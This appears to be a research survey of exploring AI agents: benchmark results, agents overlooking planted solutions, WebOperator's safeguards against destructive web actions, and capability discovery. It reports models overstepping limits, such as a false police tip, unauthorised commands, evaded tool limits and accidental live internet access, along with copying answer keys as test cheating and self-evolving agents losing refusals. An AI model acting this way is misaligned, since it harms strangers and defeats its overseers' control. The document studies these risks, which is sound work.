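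In the standard setup, every model uses the same simple interface and has to write down anything it will need later. The adapted setup uses features that a model's developer built for it, which for OpenAI's models preserve private reasoning between actions and summarise long histories. The difference first became clear in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard setup, which, as The Decoder explained, discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and summarising the history tripled the score. ARC Prize replied that it used a standard setup to make comparisons between companies fair.

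The table combines ARC Prize's September figures for GPT-6 Astra with later scores from a news report by Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, and from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Month listed in 2026 | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

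The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 appears to come from an adapted setup, because it is far above the model's standard score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.1% in November, probably also in an adapted setup.

These models succeed without trying everything. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It recorded object positions and the effects of the controls in a compact code, which it used to plan its moves. When it could also run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game and checked its predictions against what happened.

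The best current models can therefore learn an unfamiliar environment without names or instructions. Earlier models, including GPT-4.1 in Park and colleagues' grids, did poorly partly because they had trouble keeping track of what they had learned. The models tested in ScrambleToolBench are also older than those in the table, so newer ones might cope better with hidden names.

But ARC-AGI-3 and ScrambleToolBench differ in ways that matter for real software. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas ScrambleToolBench was hardest when tools also failed at random and changed their names. ARC-AGI-3 also removes misleading names as well as helpful ones, so a high score doesn't show that a model would ignore a wrong label on a button.

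### Findings the agent doesn't expect

An agent can also overlook useful information because it is looking for something else. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this by placing complete solutions to tasks in the agent's environment. They define environmental curiosity as an agent's ability to recognise and investigate something unexpected but relevant.

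The researchers used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench contains tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and SWE-bench Verified contains bugs to fix in real programs. In both, they put the solution in a file called "solution.sh" in the folder where the agent starts. In AppWorld, the simulated set of apps, they added a command called "solution", and its help page said that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

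Engländer and colleagues measured two things. A run counts as a discovery if the file or command appears in the agent's view, and as an interaction if the agent then opens, runs or otherwise refers to it in a command. For *n* attempts at a task, of which *c* are discoveries, the probability of at least one discovery in *k* attempts is

discovery@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

averaged over tasks. Interaction@k uses the same formula, with *c* as the number of interactions. Suppose an agent opens the solution in three of ten attempts. Its interaction@1 is 30%, and its interaction@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%.

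The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that they had trained on terminal tasks. The table shows the range across the three models for a single attempt, and how often gpt-oss-120b completed the tasks:

| Benchmark | Discovery (%) | Interaction (%) | Success without a planted solution (%) | Success with one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81 | 37–50 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
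| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98 | 6–17 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| AppWorld | 91–100 | 0.3–6 | 40.5 | 43.1 |

The models usually saw the solution but didn't use it. In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b had to message people who didn't have an account with a payment app. It read the list of commands, wrote out their names, including "solution", and went straight to the help page for the phone app. It correctly expected to need that app, but that expectation seems to have kept it from considering the other commands.

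The name of the file made little difference. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b interacted with a file called "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md" in only 7% of runs, about as often as with simpler names. The model could use a solution when told about it. On Terminal-Bench, telling it to find and run the file raised interaction from 37% to 95% and success from 56% to 82%. A more general prompt to think about what it had just seen, sent when the file first appeared, raised interaction to 53%.

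### Tools, reasoning and training

Giving an agent a specialised tool can make it less likely to investigate. On SWE-bench Verified, Engländer and colleagues compared agents that could only type commands with agents that also had a file editor. With the editor, gpt-oss-120b completed more tasks (50.9% instead of 46.9%) but interacted with the solution less often (11.3% instead of 17.4%). In a different agent program, its interaction rate fell by about half. The researchers suggest that an agent with an editor goes directly to editing, while one without it has to examine its surroundings first.

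More reasoning had the opposite effect on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, the share of runs in which gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution rose from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench and from 0.8% to 17.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Extra reasoning didn't help on AppWorld, where the solution was one command in a list of familiar apps and the rate stayed below 1%.

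Prompting the agent to explore and to investigate every file also raised interaction on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%. The same instructions raised success on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, from 40.0% to 44.5%. Paying more attention to the environment may therefore help slightly with ordinary work too.

The researchers trained versions of Command A Reasoning on different sets of tasks to compare the effects. On AppWorld, the version trained on AppWorld tasks succeeded in one attempt 44% of the time, compared with 35% for the version trained on a wider range of terminal tasks. But it interacted with the solution less often (3.7% compared with 6.3%). Over ten attempts, the version with wider training solved slightly more tasks (about 69% compared with 66%), presumably because its attempts were more varied.

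Training on similar tasks doesn't always make a model explore less. On SWE-bench Verified, a model trained on software faults interacted with the solution in 21.5% of runs, compared with 14.8% for the model trained on terminal tasks. The researchers also tried three kinds of training intended to make models use unexpected information, including examples in which files disappeared and returned, but none raised the interaction rate.

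### Should an agent use a planted answer?

An agent is sometimes right to ignore a planted answer. If someone asks it to repair a program and the folder already contains a working repair, using that repair saves time. But if the task is a test, a file called "solution" may be an answer key left there by accident, and copying it would be cheating. An agent that had learned not to exploit such files would get a low interaction score even though it had behaved well.

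Engländer and colleagues looked for signs of this by using GLM-4.7 to classify the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 produced after encountering a solution they didn't use. The classifications included no cases of suspecting a trap, and at most 5% of cases on any benchmark contained a stated preference for the model's own approach. On SWE-bench Verified, more than 96% of the reasoning didn't mention the solution. The researchers checked 50 classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct.

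This makes deliberate refusal an unlikely explanation for most of the results, but a model could still have learned in training to avoid answer files, without writing down a reason. The researchers argue that if the avoidance were deliberate, it wouldn't have become less common with more reasoning. But a model that reasons longer might also find more excuses to use an answer it should leave alone.

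The interaction measure can't separate these possibilities because it treats reading a file and copying its contents as the same thing. A careful agent could open the file, realise what it is and ask the user whether it may use it. Counting how often agents notice, open, use and report a solution would distinguish careful behaviour from both inattention and cheating.

The distinction also matters when exploration produces training data. If an agent completes a task by running "solution.sh", the result is correct and a judge model will probably accept it. But a later agent trained on that demonstration learns to look for a file that most software doesn't contain instead of learning how to do the task.

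## What harm can an agent do while it explores?

Exploration is risky because an agent learns what an action does by taking it, and it can't always reverse the result. An agent that opens an unexpected file in a test folder is unlikely to hurt anyone, but one exploring a real email account might send a message just to find out what the "Send" button does. Deleting the sender's copy wouldn't remove the message from the recipient's inbox.

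An assigned task gives an agent some idea of what is out of bounds. If someone asks for the price of a flight, the agent can infer that it shouldn't buy one. In undirected exploration there is no task, so the agent's instructions don't distinguish looking up a flight from buying it. The usual scores don't discourage the purchase either. ScreenSearch, for example, earns a point for reaching a new screen, so it would earn one for reaching an order confirmation page it hadn't seen before.

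Exploring agents also take many more actions than agents with a single task. Suppose one action in a thousand causes permanent harm. An agent that carries out a seven-step task then has a 0.7% chance of causing some. If it explores for 600 actions, as SAGE did in each app, the chance is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45.

A language model's prior knowledge can lower this risk, because the model can recognise that "Delete account" is a serious step, while Monkey clicks regardless of the label. But Zhao and colleagues argued that models favour an app's main functions, and these are often the ones with consequences. For example, an agent might buy something while exploring a shopping app or send a message while exploring an email program.

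### Where the agents explored

Murty and colleagues tested BAGEL only offline, and they warned that an agent exploring real websites could violate the sites' terms of service. The pages in MiniWoB++ are artificial, so the flights an agent books and the emails it sends there don't affect real people. ToolQA's tools mostly look things up or calculate, so a wrong call usually results in an error message at worst.

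Other researchers used software they could reset, such as WebArena's copied sites, Nica and colleagues' private GitLab and Mao and colleagues' sandbox. A reset restores whatever the agent changed inside the copy. Restarting a program, as OSExpert does before each branch of its search, protects less because it doesn't by itself recover a file the agent has overwritten.

Some exploration has taken place on real services, including 15 live websites for NNetNav and Google Mail and WeChat in the Android tests. Of the methods described so far, WebChallenger has the clearest rule about what to avoid. It skips login links and any button that might change the site. This prevents most purchases and posts as long as the buttons are clearly labelled, but it also keeps the program from learning what those buttons lead to. A program with this rule would have found very little on the new GitLab site in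 Nica and colleagues' test, because it couldn't have created a project.

### Trying reversible actions first

WebChallenger's rule excludes risky buttons completely, whereas *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent press them but makes it try other actions first. WebOperator carries out assigned tasks on websites by tree search. On each page, a language model proposes several actions and scores how useful each is likely to be. The agent takes one and keeps the others on a list, so that it can return to an earlier page and try one of them.

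An agent can return to an earlier page only if that page still works as it did. Dihan and colleagues therefore divide everything the agent can change into two kinds. Temporary state includes open menus, ticked boxes and the scroll position, all of which the agent can restore. Persistent state includes data on the website's server and in the browser's cookies. They call any action that changes persistent state destructive, even one the user wanted, such as posting a comment.

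WebOperator checks for destructive actions twice. The first check runs before the action and uses simple rules. It flags the Enter key, which often submits a form, and clicks on buttons, except those with labels such as "Back", "Search" or "Refresh". It treats links, menus and scrolling as safe.

The second check runs after the action and examines the requests that the browser sent to the website. Browsers normally use GET to fetch information and POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE to change something. If the action caused any of those last four, WebOperator treats the site as changed. It then discards every page it had saved for a possible return and continues the search from the current one.

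WebOperator prefers safe actions early in a run and postpones destructive ones until its progress on the task seems to justify them. Its list of untried actions holds only four. When the list is full, WebOperator keeps at most one destructive action, the one with the highest score, because taking it would make the rest of the list useless.

When the agent wants to go back, it tests the route first:

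1. It finds the nearest checkpoint, a page that has its own web address and looks the same after reloading.
2. It opens the checkpoint in a second browser tab.
3. It repeats the recorded actions that led from there to the target page. Before each one, it compares the page with a snapshot from the first visit.
4. If a page doesn't match, the agent abandons the attempt and stays where it was. If every page matches, it continues from the target page.

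This test often lets WebOperator detect a failed replay before it relies on the route, which addresses a weakness of the replay that Lu and colleagues suggested for websites.

### How much the precautions helped

With GPT-4o and up to 20 steps per task, WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks. With ten steps, it completed 42.7%. WebPilot, the best earlier tree-search agent in the comparison, scored 37.2% with the same model and ten steps for each part of a task. Dihan and colleagues took that score from WebPilot's paper, so other differences in the set-up may have contributed to the gap. WebOperator went back at least once in around 40% of its successes.

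The researchers also added the components one at a time on a smaller set of 155 tasks. The table shows the main stages, with the number of tasks calculated from the percentages:

| Version | Tasks completed | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, one action proposed at a time | 74 | 47.7 |
| Several varied proposals, invalid ones removed | 85 | 54.8 |
| Simple tree search added | 80 | 51.6 |
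| Destructive-action checks and checkpoints added | 80 | 51.6 |
| New rule for choosing actions added | 91 | 58.7 |
| Backtracking tested in a second tab | 93 | 60.0 |

Letting the agent go back without precautions lowered its score, and adding checks for destructive actions didn't raise it. With both the checks and checkpoints, the agent completed four more tasks on the forum site and four fewer on the map site. The map site is read-only, so the losses there must come from the checkpoints or from chance.

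The largest gain in the second half of the table, 11 tasks, came with the rule for choosing actions. This rule postpones destructive actions but also makes the agent slower to declare a task finished, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Testing the route in a second tab added two tasks, too few to rule out chance.

These scores measure whether the agent completed its tasks, not how much damage it did on the way. WebArena's checking programs compare the result of a run with the intended result, so an agent that posted an unwanted comment and then found the right answer could still pass. The results therefore show that an agent can take precautions without losing performance, but not how many harmful actions the precautions prevented.

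### What a page doesn't show

Only about 37% of the actions flagged by WebOperator's first check changed persistent state, so an explorer that refused every flagged action would mostly refuse harmless ones. Dihan and colleagues kept the check simple so that it would run quickly. They expect that a more precise check would need a language model to reason about each action, or a model trained to predict its effects.

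The 37% figure describes false alarms. An agent can also miss a dangerous action, because a control's type and label don't determine what it does. WebOperator's rules treat ticking a box as safe, but on some settings pages this saves the change at once. WebOperator's second check would probably detect the change, but only after it had happened. A website can also break convention by changing its data in response to a GET request, and then both checks could fail.

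Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can fail on unusual controls and lead to irreversible changes. They describe the second browser tab as a backup that keeps the search safe. It protects the agent's place in the main tab, but both tabs use the same website, so replaying a click on "Send" in the second tab would send the message again. Comparing snapshots might stop the replay before that click, but it couldn't unsend the first message.

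Even a perfect record of what changed on the server wouldn't show how much the change matters. Saving a draft and submitting a legal complaint may each send a single POST request from a button marked "Continue". To tell them apart, an agent has to understand what the form is for and who will read it. A language model's general knowledge is more useful for this than a rule about buttons. Dihan and colleagues describe two systems that use models this way. WebGuard trains a model to classify web actions as safe, low-risk or high-risk. InferAct has a second language model simulate an action's effect and warns the user before a risky action.

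WebOperator also depends on having a task. It postpones a destructive action until the task seems to need it, and it decides this using scores that measure progress towards the user's goal. Undirected exploration has no such goal, so the agent never reaches a point where a task justifies pressing "Submit". It can avoid the button altogether, as WebChallenger does, or press it to see what happens.

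### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely indicated that it might have information about one of the cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic said the model's job was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages".

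The model had to invent a task that suited the page and carry it out, as an agent does in instruction-first exploration. Nobody had asked it to contact the police. Submitting a tip is the obvious use of a tip form, so a model relying on prior knowledge could easily propose it, and the task is feasible because the form works. But the model had no information about the case, unlike most people who submit tips.

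A filter like BAGEL's might not have caught the problem. If the instruction was to submit a tip about a case, this run fulfilled it, so the filter could have stored the run as a good demonstration. A later agent might then repeat the harmful action.

The website's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than 11 weeks later. The department responded that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators", and that companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

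Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company notified the police, describes several kinds of misbehaviour. Models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. They also ran unauthorised commands on a server, accessed restricted data and evaded the limits on a web-reading tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

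Most of these cases are less relevant to exploration than the false tip. Fortune reported that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. In such cases, the agent already has a goal and pursues it too far. In a separate incident, for example, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. A clearer limit might not have prevented that. The model that sent the police tip may have had no such limit, but Fortune's article doesn't say whether its instructions covered submitting forms.

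The tip shows that a self-assigned task can affect strangers, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). According to a Ukrainian news article, the suspension applied to all internal evaluations and was to last until Anthropic was confident it could control its agents (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*).

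### Copies or live websites

In an isolated copy of the software, an agent can press "Send", "Buy" and "Delete" as often as it needs to, and the researchers can reset the copy afterwards. This removes most of the harm without hiding half of the program from the agent. A copy also makes the results easier to check, because the researchers can inspect its data directly and start every run from the same state.

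But researchers have to build the copy. They can install their own GitLab, since the company allows this, but they have to imitate a bank's or an airline's website. An imitation includes only the behaviour they thought of, so it may leave out the quirks that exploration is supposed to discover.

What an agent learns on one set of sites also transfers only partly to another. NNetNav's small model did worse on WebArena's copies of websites after training only on live sites than after training on the copies. An agent trained on copies may likewise do worse on live sites, which change their content, show different pages to different visitors and sometimes fail to load. Dihan and colleagues note that on a very changeable site, WebOperator's attempts to go back may always fail, leaving it with an ordinary forward-only search. Its precautions are therefore least dependable on live sites, where mistakes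 affect real people.

When an action changes something, these limitations usually matter less than the risk of harm. An agent that learns an outdated checkout procedure on a copy of a site can correct itself later, but one that learns on the real site can't always cancel the orders it places. Live exploration is easier to defend when the agent only reads pages, or when the site's owner has agreed to the test and can reverse the changes. Even reading can break a site's terms of service, as Murty and colleagues' warning implies.

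A copy protects outsiders only if the agent can't reach anything else. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was doing assigned tasks, but an exploring agent would face the same problem and has even more reason to try whatever it can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the test's 43 runs. The institute used to allow internet access in its cybersecurity tests as standard, but according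 to the assessment it no longer does.

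## Can exploration uncover capabilities that nobody intended?

An exploring agent may find something that nobody meant it to have, like the accidental internet access in Anthropic's security tests. "Unintended capability" can refer to several things, which researchers study in different ways:

- A hidden software function is something a program can do that its makers didn't mean to expose, such as a page that shows one customer another customer's orders.
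- An unknown model ability is something a language model can do that its developers weren't aware of.
- An unsafe stored skill is a habit or tool that an agent saves because it worked, then reuses where it causes harm.

### One model testing another

Developers learn what a new model can do from benchmarks and from trial and error, but a benchmark contains only the tasks that someone thought to include. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) instead had one language model, the scientist, invent tasks for another, the subject. The same model can play both roles. Their method, ACD, keeps an archive of discoveries, as their earlier Intelligent Go-Explore did.

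1. The scientist sees a sample of tasks from the archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a sentence.
2. It writes a new task family, which consists of two versions of a task, instructions and a scoring rule in Python. If the task has no single correct answer, the rule uses GPT-4o as a judge.
3. ACD tries the tasks on the subject. The scientist then corrects mistakes or adjusts the difficulty, with up to five revisions.
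4. ACD finds the five most similar families in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new". If it isn't, ACD discards it.
5. ACD scores the subject over five attempts, with a pass mark of 60%, and records an ability or a failure.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new task families, including puzzles, programming, music and legal writing. The run cost $450, or about 34 cents per family. At the end, around a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still new enough to keep.

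Some of the failures were on very simple tasks. When asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. In another task, it correctly reversed the words of a sentence and capitalised them, but did not replace "dog" with "cat". When Llama3-8B was the subject, it failed to rotate a three-by-three grid and got stuck repeating itself on a logic puzzle. GPT-4o's training data ended before Llama3-8B's release, so GPT-4o had to discover these failures by testing.

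The surprising successes are less convincing. In one, GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, and Lu and colleagues couldn't find that version online. But its opening clues come from a famous 1960s puzzle, so GPT-4o may have remembered much of the answer. In another, it had to describe a solid object from three flat views. The front view was a square four units high with a three-unit triangle on top, but the side view was only five units high, so no object fits both views if they are taken literally. GPT-4o answered that the object was a square pyramid, which would look like a plain triangle from the front, and ACD counted this as a success.

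### Checking the discoveries

Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the GPT-4o tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human scores (F1 = 0.86), but more of the errors were false passes than false failures. Agreement was lowest on the tasks reviewers considered very difficult. As tasks became harder, the automatic success rate stayed about the same, while the success rate based on human scores fell steeply. ACD is therefore least reliable when it reports an unexpected success on a hard task, the kind of discovery that would matter most.

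ACD also can't identify which results are surprising. Survey participants marked about 37% of the tasks as surprising, too many for that label to be a useful filter. The researchers asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but its choices often differed from their own, so they chose the examples by hand.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) warns that researchers can mistake an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key for a failure of the model. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses several checks to prevent this when testing agents. A test is valid only if a reference solution passes it and doing nothing fails it. Another model also reviews the test for shortcuts and missing requirements.

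When an agent fails, ProbeAgent creates new tasks that keep the suspected cause but change details such as the subject or file format. If the same error appears in at least two-thirds of three or more such tasks, ProbeAgent treats it as a habit of the agent. Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of models and agent programs. For example, some agents planned an action but never carried it out. ProbeAgent looks only for failures, so it wouldn't report an ability that nobody expected.

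### What ACD offers safety testing

As a hypothetical example, Lu and colleagues suggest that ACD could reveal a way around a model's safeguards before release, giving developers time to fix it. The surprising results they highlight involve puzzles, simple instructions and creative writing, so the experiments don't show how well ACD finds dangerous abilities.

ACD's developers recommend using it to supplement existing safety tests, with some human review. Because the scientist writes code that ACD then runs, they kept that code in isolated containers and told the model not to use the internet or read files. All the tasks were text questions with a single reply, so ACD didn't test what a model could do with tools over many steps. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) reuses and extends ACD's instructions for writing tasks.

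### Agents that become less safe as they improve

ACD looks for unknown abilities on purpose. An agent can also acquire unsafe behaviour without anyone looking for it, as Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found when they tested agents that change themselves. They describe an agent by four parts that it can change:

θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow).

The workflow is the order in which the agent carries out its steps. After task *i*, an update rule *f* uses the trajectory τᵢ and the feedback rᵢ to produce the next version:

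θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ).

The feedback usually measures how well the agent did the task, so a change that makes the agent more successful but less careful counts as an improvement. Shao and colleagues call this harmful drift misevolution and found examples in all four parts.

SEAgent is one agent that changed its model through training. Afterward, it carried out harmful requests that it had previously refused, and it clicked a button on a phishing page, which the untrained agent hadn't done. The researchers attribute this to a loss of risk awareness. But in their example, the untrained agent had clicked on a text box and got stuck, so some of its earlier safety may have come from being unable to finish the task.

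Self-training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the practice material seems harmless. Researchers tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model writes and solves its own programming problems. They found nothing explicitly unsafe in the problems or solutions they examined, yet the models gave more unsafe answers after training.

For memory and workflow, they measured how agents responded to requests for malicious code before and after the changes. They also tried adding a safety prompt. The table shows the results in percent:

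| What changed | Response | Before | After | After, with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The memory belonged to a coding agent that saved strategies from earlier programming tasks. These strategies also raised its success on 50 programming tasks from 46% to 60%. The safety prompt told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. This prompt restored just over a quarter of the lost refusals without reducing success on the programming tasks.

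The optimised workflow generated three answers and tended to select the most complete one, which for a harmful request could also be the most harmful. In this case, the prompt recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals.

Memory can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In one simulation, a customer-service agent behaved consistently for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its unsafe responses rose sharply. In the larger version of this experiment, the researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the results show how models respond to misleading memories but not how often agents would form them on their own.

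### Unsafe tools in later tasks

Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, and the agent could write and save a tool to complete it. The second was similar but raised a security risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent handled the second task safely.

Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In 34.5% of all second tasks the saved tool was flawed, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without necessary checks. Scanning each new tool for flaws would therefore miss nearly half of the unsafe results.

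The rates ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o, a difference of only five cases out of 25 pairs. Gemini also judged the results, including its own. Its verdicts agreed well with human ones, but the researchers checked this only for GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, so Gemini could still have rated its own results too favorably.

In a separate set of more realistic examples, a user working in a test environment asked an agent to make two folders identical, and the agent wrote a tool that copied files and deleted any extras. When next asked to update one settings file on a live system, the agent chose the same tool, which would have deleted all the other settings files. Another agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool removed names and phone numbers but left ages and postcodes, which could help someone identify the patients.

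An explorer that saves skills, as OSExpert does, could make the same kind of mistake by recording that a skill worked but not why it was safe in that setting.

The researchers also asked agents to build tools from 371 software projects that contained hidden malicious code. Six models each refused between 0.27% and 7.28% of the projects. When instructed to check for safety, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.5%, so both still accepted nearly a third. The test included no harmless projects, so it doesn't show how many of those the agents would refuse under the same instruction.

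For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose scanning each tool before saving it and having a model check it again before each reuse, but they didn't test this.

### Measurements from 2026

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the tool tests with newer models in February. The unsafe reuse rate averaged 43% across 11 models, ranging from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. Both studies come largely from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, share several authors and use tests of the same size, so the second isn't an independent replication.

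The lower average also doesn't show that newer models are safer. The earlier study counted every unsafe result in the second task, whereas the newer measure counts one only if the agent reused a saved tool. Agents that hadn't changed themselves all scored zero on the newer measure, but they would have scored zero even if they had handled the second task dangerously, because they had no saved tools to reuse.

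Liu and colleagues then reminded ten of the models that their tools and any downloaded code might be unsafe. The average rate of unsafe reuse fell from 43% to 35%. Half of that improvement came from Gemini 3 Pro, whose rate fell from 56% to 16%. Two models' rates didn't change, and Kimi K2's rose from 40% to 52%, a difference of three cases.

The same reminder lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate for malicious projects from 86% to 3%, but Seed-OSS-36B's rate stayed at 89%, so a prompt that works for one model may have no effect on another.

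Agents that change themselves can also become safer. The same report describes agents that spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite their own instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tested each model on 30 web pages with hidden text meant to take control of it. The attacks succeeded less often against all four models, dropping from 16 successes to 10 for Qwen3-32B. The researchers think this happened because many popular posts on Moltbook discussed security.

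### Measuring unsafe skills

*SkillHarness* (2026) measures the problem more directly for agents that propose their own exploration goals. People review the learned skills against a benchmark's safety rules and calculate the unsafe skill rate:

unsafe skills / all learned skills.

This rate doesn't depend on how often the agent uses each skill. If two of 40 skills break a rule, the rate is 5%, even if the agent uses those two in half of its tasks.

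Checking skills one at a time can also miss harmful combinations. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that individually safe tools can become dangerous together. For instance, an agent could use one tool to read private files and another to publish their contents. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) argues that agents need safeguards at every stage, from writing a skill to reusing it.

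### Do priors hide dangerous functions or help find them?

A language model's prior could make hidden software functions harder to find. The prior favours common uses, so a guided explorer may never try the odd sequence of actions that exposes a dangerous function. The agents that ignored planted solutions show that a model can easily overlook something it doesn't expect, even in plain view.

ACD provides indirect evidence that a model's prior limits its search. Lu and colleagues ran GPT-4o as both scientist and subject three times, with 500 rounds each, and it produced a similar range of tasks every time. They interpret this as a stable "capability signature" of the tested model, but it could instead reflect the kinds of tasks GPT-4o tends to write. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tasks for GPT-4o, it covered most of the same areas and added stranger tasks, such as biology inspired by quantum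 physics, though none were dangerous. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientist models.

The opposite view is that prior knowledge makes dangerous functions easier to find, because the model knows what kinds of weaknesses programs have and how someone could exploit them. Liu and colleagues found that models with stronger general reasoning did better at security challenges in which they had to break into a system and find hidden text. This only partly supports the view, because the models had been told to look for a way in and the result concerns reasoning ability more than prior knowledge.

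The crashes that Xu and colleagues found in Android apps offer some support for both views. A crash is unintended behaviour, though it seldom lets a user do anything new. Random clicking found more crashes than a model that chose every action, and random clicking with a model's help when it got stuck found the most.

The instructions may determine which effect is stronger. A model asked for tasks a typical user might want is unlikely to look for weaknesses, but it can use its knowledge of security if asked to find them. None of these studies compared how many dangerous functions guided, random and systematic explorers found in the same software. Until researchers do, a guided search that finds nothing dangerous is weak evidence that software is safe, particularly if only one model directed it.

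An explorer that kept entirely to common uses could still build up a collection of unsafe tools. The tools in Shao and colleagues' tests came from ordinary requests, such as copying files or checking web addresses. In one case, the agent wrote the tool in a conventional way and assumed that a standard function's default behaviour was secure.
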